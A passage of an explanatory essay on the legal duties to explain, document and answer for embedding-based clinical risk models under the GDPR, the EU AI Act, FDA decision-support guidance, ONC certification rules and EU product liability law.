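Many clinical uses fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a person makes the decision. A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 33 percent, examines the patient and then arranges a home visit has not made a solely automated decision. If a nurse simply calls everyone above 30 percent, the decision is closer to being solely automated. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* describes the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment (2023), under which a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The same reasoning might extend to the nurse's list, but not getting a call may not affect a patient significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

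Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions based on health data, allowing them only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards in both cases. Turning the note into 768 numbers would probably not avoid this restriction, because the decision would still use information about her health.

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions even when a human makes them. Under Article 86, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand one from the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, if it based a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

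Article 86 may also require less than the GDPR. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". A hospital could say that the model estimated the patient's risk at 27 percent, that the hospital calls people above 30 percent, and that a nurse saw no other reason to call. This explains the model's role but not how the model arrived at 27 percent. If the nurse had relied only on the score, this would explain little of the decision, because the score would be its main element. The wording does not make clear how much the hospital would then have to explain about how the model produced the score.

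The right covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes credit scoring, risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, emergency patient triage, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. The European Commission's examples exclude from this last category a tool that only identifies people in need of preventive care, as long as its output is not used to prioritise them. A hospital that can make only 20 calls a day uses its readmission scores to prioritise patients, so it could not safely rely on this exclusion.

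Diagnostic software is often classed as high-risk for a different reason, because it is a medical device under the product laws in Annex I. Patients then have no right under Article 86, although the Act's duties towards the hospital and its doctors still apply.

Those duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

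| Articles | Systems covered | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| 13, 14 and 25 | Annex III, such as credit scoring and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| 13, 14 and 25 | Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | Annex III only | 2 August 2026 |

Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a consolidated text of the start dates, lists no exception for Article 86, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk starts only in December 2027, so a patient who asked for an explanation in December 2026 would probably be told that no system is legally high-risk yet. Someone could argue that the right already applies, because Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list.

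Systems on the market before the relevant start date stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Replacing the encoder could well count as a significant change, since it changes every input to the downstream model. A hospital that updates its encoder would then take on the full set of duties, which unfortunately gives hospitals a reason to keep ageing encoders.

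### Letting a professional check the advice

In US healthcare, the rules on explanation focus on the professional. A federal law of December 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so developers of that software do not need to go through the device process of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets this law.

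The software has to meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, so a model that uses embeddings of CT scans cannot qualify, however well the developer explains it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the other three. The software must display or analyse medical information, support a professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, and let the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

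The FDA issued its current guidance on clinical decision support software on January 29, 2026, replacing a version released on January 6. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the software or its labelling should identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the healthcare professional should see relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown.

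An embedding-based model can meet most of the items on this list. Its required inputs are a discharge note and laboratory results, and its developer can describe the validation as fully as for any other model. The software can also warn that a test is missing or that the note was too long for the encoder.

It is unclear whether this is enough for a doctor to review the basis for one recommendation. On a generous reading, a doctor who knows how the model performs and has the patient's chart can form an independent view. A strict reading requires that the doctor be able to see what in this patient's record produced the score. FDA's list of general facts about the software fits the generous reading, but the statute's reference to the basis for the recommendations themselves fits the strict one better. When the note's embedding raises the patient's predicted risk from 24 to 33 percent, a doctor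 who can't tell what in the note caused the rise can only accept it or ignore it.

A cautious developer should therefore show the named features, the note's total contribution and the passages whose removal changes the score most. The National Law Review reports that, under the 2026 guidance, the FDA will also consider how automated the software is and how quickly the professional has to decide. An explanation that takes seven minutes to compute could be fast enough for a discharge planner but too slow for a doctor responding to a sepsis alarm.

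Software that fails this test is still legal, but it loses the exclusion, so FDA can regulate it as a device. The agency can then examine evidence of how well the software works, whether or not a doctor can review each score. In that sense, the law lets developers choose between explanation and validation, the same alternatives that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam debated.

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act will require transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups. It must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable",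 so it is difficult to argue that every high-risk system needs a feature that explains individual scores.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. Their interpretation may take into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", so the standard depends partly on the state of the art.

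A model with embeddings could formally meet these articles if its instructions are good and its users can overrule it, but oversight might still not work in practice. Clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues could reject a biased model, and it still made them less accurate.

### Documenting the system

Documentation is the easiest of the four duties for an embedding-based model to meet, because it concerns the system rather than an individual patient. In the United States, the main federal requirement covers developers of certified health IT, the record systems that meet a government certification standard. The current rules on decision support, set out in ONC (2024), require these developers to give users details, called "source attributes", about any predictive tools they supply as part of a certified system. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification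 Program* (2026) notes that the office responsible for certification calls these requirements an AI "model card".

This duty may not last. In December 2025, the same office, now called ASTP/ONC, proposed a rule known as HTI-5 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). The rule would remove 34 of 60 certification criteria and revise seven, and one of the revisions would remove the model card. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The comment period closed in February 2026, and in August the office's website still described the rule as a proposal.

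The existing duty to provide a model card applies only to tools supplied with certified software, so a hospital that builds its own readmission model from a downloaded encoder does not have to provide one.

Where documentation is mandatory, a buyer reading the entry under "inputs" needs to know which parts of the record go into the text, how the developer formats them, which version of which encoder processes them, and how much text the encoder can take. An entry that says only "768 numerical features" would be accurate but useless to the buyer. The developer can provide all of these details without explaining any of the embedding's dimensions. It may not be able to describe the encoder's pretraining data, because the supplier may never have disclosed them.

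### Answering for harm

People can be responsible for a system they can't explain. A hospital can compensate a patient whose risk its model got wrong, even if nobody knows what a given dimension of the embedding represents. The difficulty is mostly in proving who is responsible.

Suppose an encoder update lowers the patient's score from 33 to 27 percent, nobody calls her, and she returns with kidney failure. If the model used only named features, her lawyer could look for a wrong value, such as a missing admission. With an embedding, the lawyer needs the text the encoder received, both versions of the encoder, and the results of any tests the hospital ran after the update. A hospital that kept these records for its audits can reconstruct what happened. Without them, the hospital may be unable to defend itself or the patient may be unable to prove her case, depending on who has the burden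 of proof.

European law is shifting the burden of proof towards manufacturers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to by a court, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. An encoder's opacity could therefore weaken its manufacturer's legal defense instead of helping it.

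A 2024 US regulation implementing section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits organisations that receive federal health funding from discriminating through patient care decision support tools. As issued, the rule also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use "input variables or factors that measure" race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

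That wording is hard to apply to embeddings. No dimension was designed to measure race, but a probe can sometimes recover race from all the dimensions together. If a note begins "72-year-old Black woman", a hospital would have a weak case for claiming that its model has no such input, because the text is an input to the system and states her age, race and sex. The case is less clear if staff have removed such words, since other words in the note can still indicate race. The general ban on discrimination applies either way, so it makes sense to test the model's errors by group however its inputs are legally classified.

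Such tests need data on race and other protected attributes, which European privacy law restricts. Article 4a of the AI Act, added by the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, lets providers and deployers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data will not do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, which makes repeated audits awkward because the hospital needs the same data again after each change of encoder.

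### Who can supply the explanation

The knowledge needed for an explanation is usually divided among several organisations and people.

| Who | What they have | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder supplier | Encoder weights, pretraining data, old versions | The risk model and patients' outcomes |
| Model developer | Downstream weights, text format, validation results | The weights of a hosted encoder |
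| Hospital | Patients' records, local outcomes, threshold for action | The means to rerun the model |
| Clinician | Knowledge of the patient | Access to either model |

The patient could get accurate answers from everyone involved and still not learn why she scored 33 percent. If she asks her doctor, the doctor may refer her to the hospital, which then asks the developer. The developer reports that dimension 417 raised her score by 0.06. The encoder's supplier can't add anything, because it has never trained a model to predict readmission.

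The legal duty to explain a decision can fall on an organisation that knows little about the model. Under Regulation B, the lender must give the reasons. Under the GDPR, the duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and under Article 86 of the AI Act it falls on the deployer. For the readmission model, the hospital would usually be both, though it often knows the least about how the model works. It cannot meet its duty by forwarding a question to a supplier that doesn't reply.

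Once it applies, Article 25 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to specify in writing the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. A hospital that builds its own model and puts it into use becomes the provider as well as the deployer, so it would have to make this agreement with the encoder's supplier.

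Suppliers that release components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the duty to make an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Whether an encoder adapted from a general language model still counts as one is debatable. The exemption is less important because a hospital can rerun a downloaded encoder for as long as it likes, but the hospital still can't obtain an account of the pretraining data from the weights.

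Most explanations of a single decision require someone to be able to change a record, rerun the whole system and see the new score. This requires access to the encoder but no understanding of its dimensions. A hospital that rents an encoder should therefore secure a contractual right to rerun the exact version for as long as a patient can challenge a decision. It should also agree with the model's developer on who will do this work and how quickly, since under the GDPR an organisation normally has one month to answer a request.

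If nobody can run the system again, the information missing from the explanation cannot be recovered later. A lender would then have no reasons it could truthfully give. A European hospital would still have to explain any solely automated decision, even if it considered the model too complex to explain. That particular duty would not apply if a doctor made a real decision about each patient, but approving every score without considering it may not count as a human decision.
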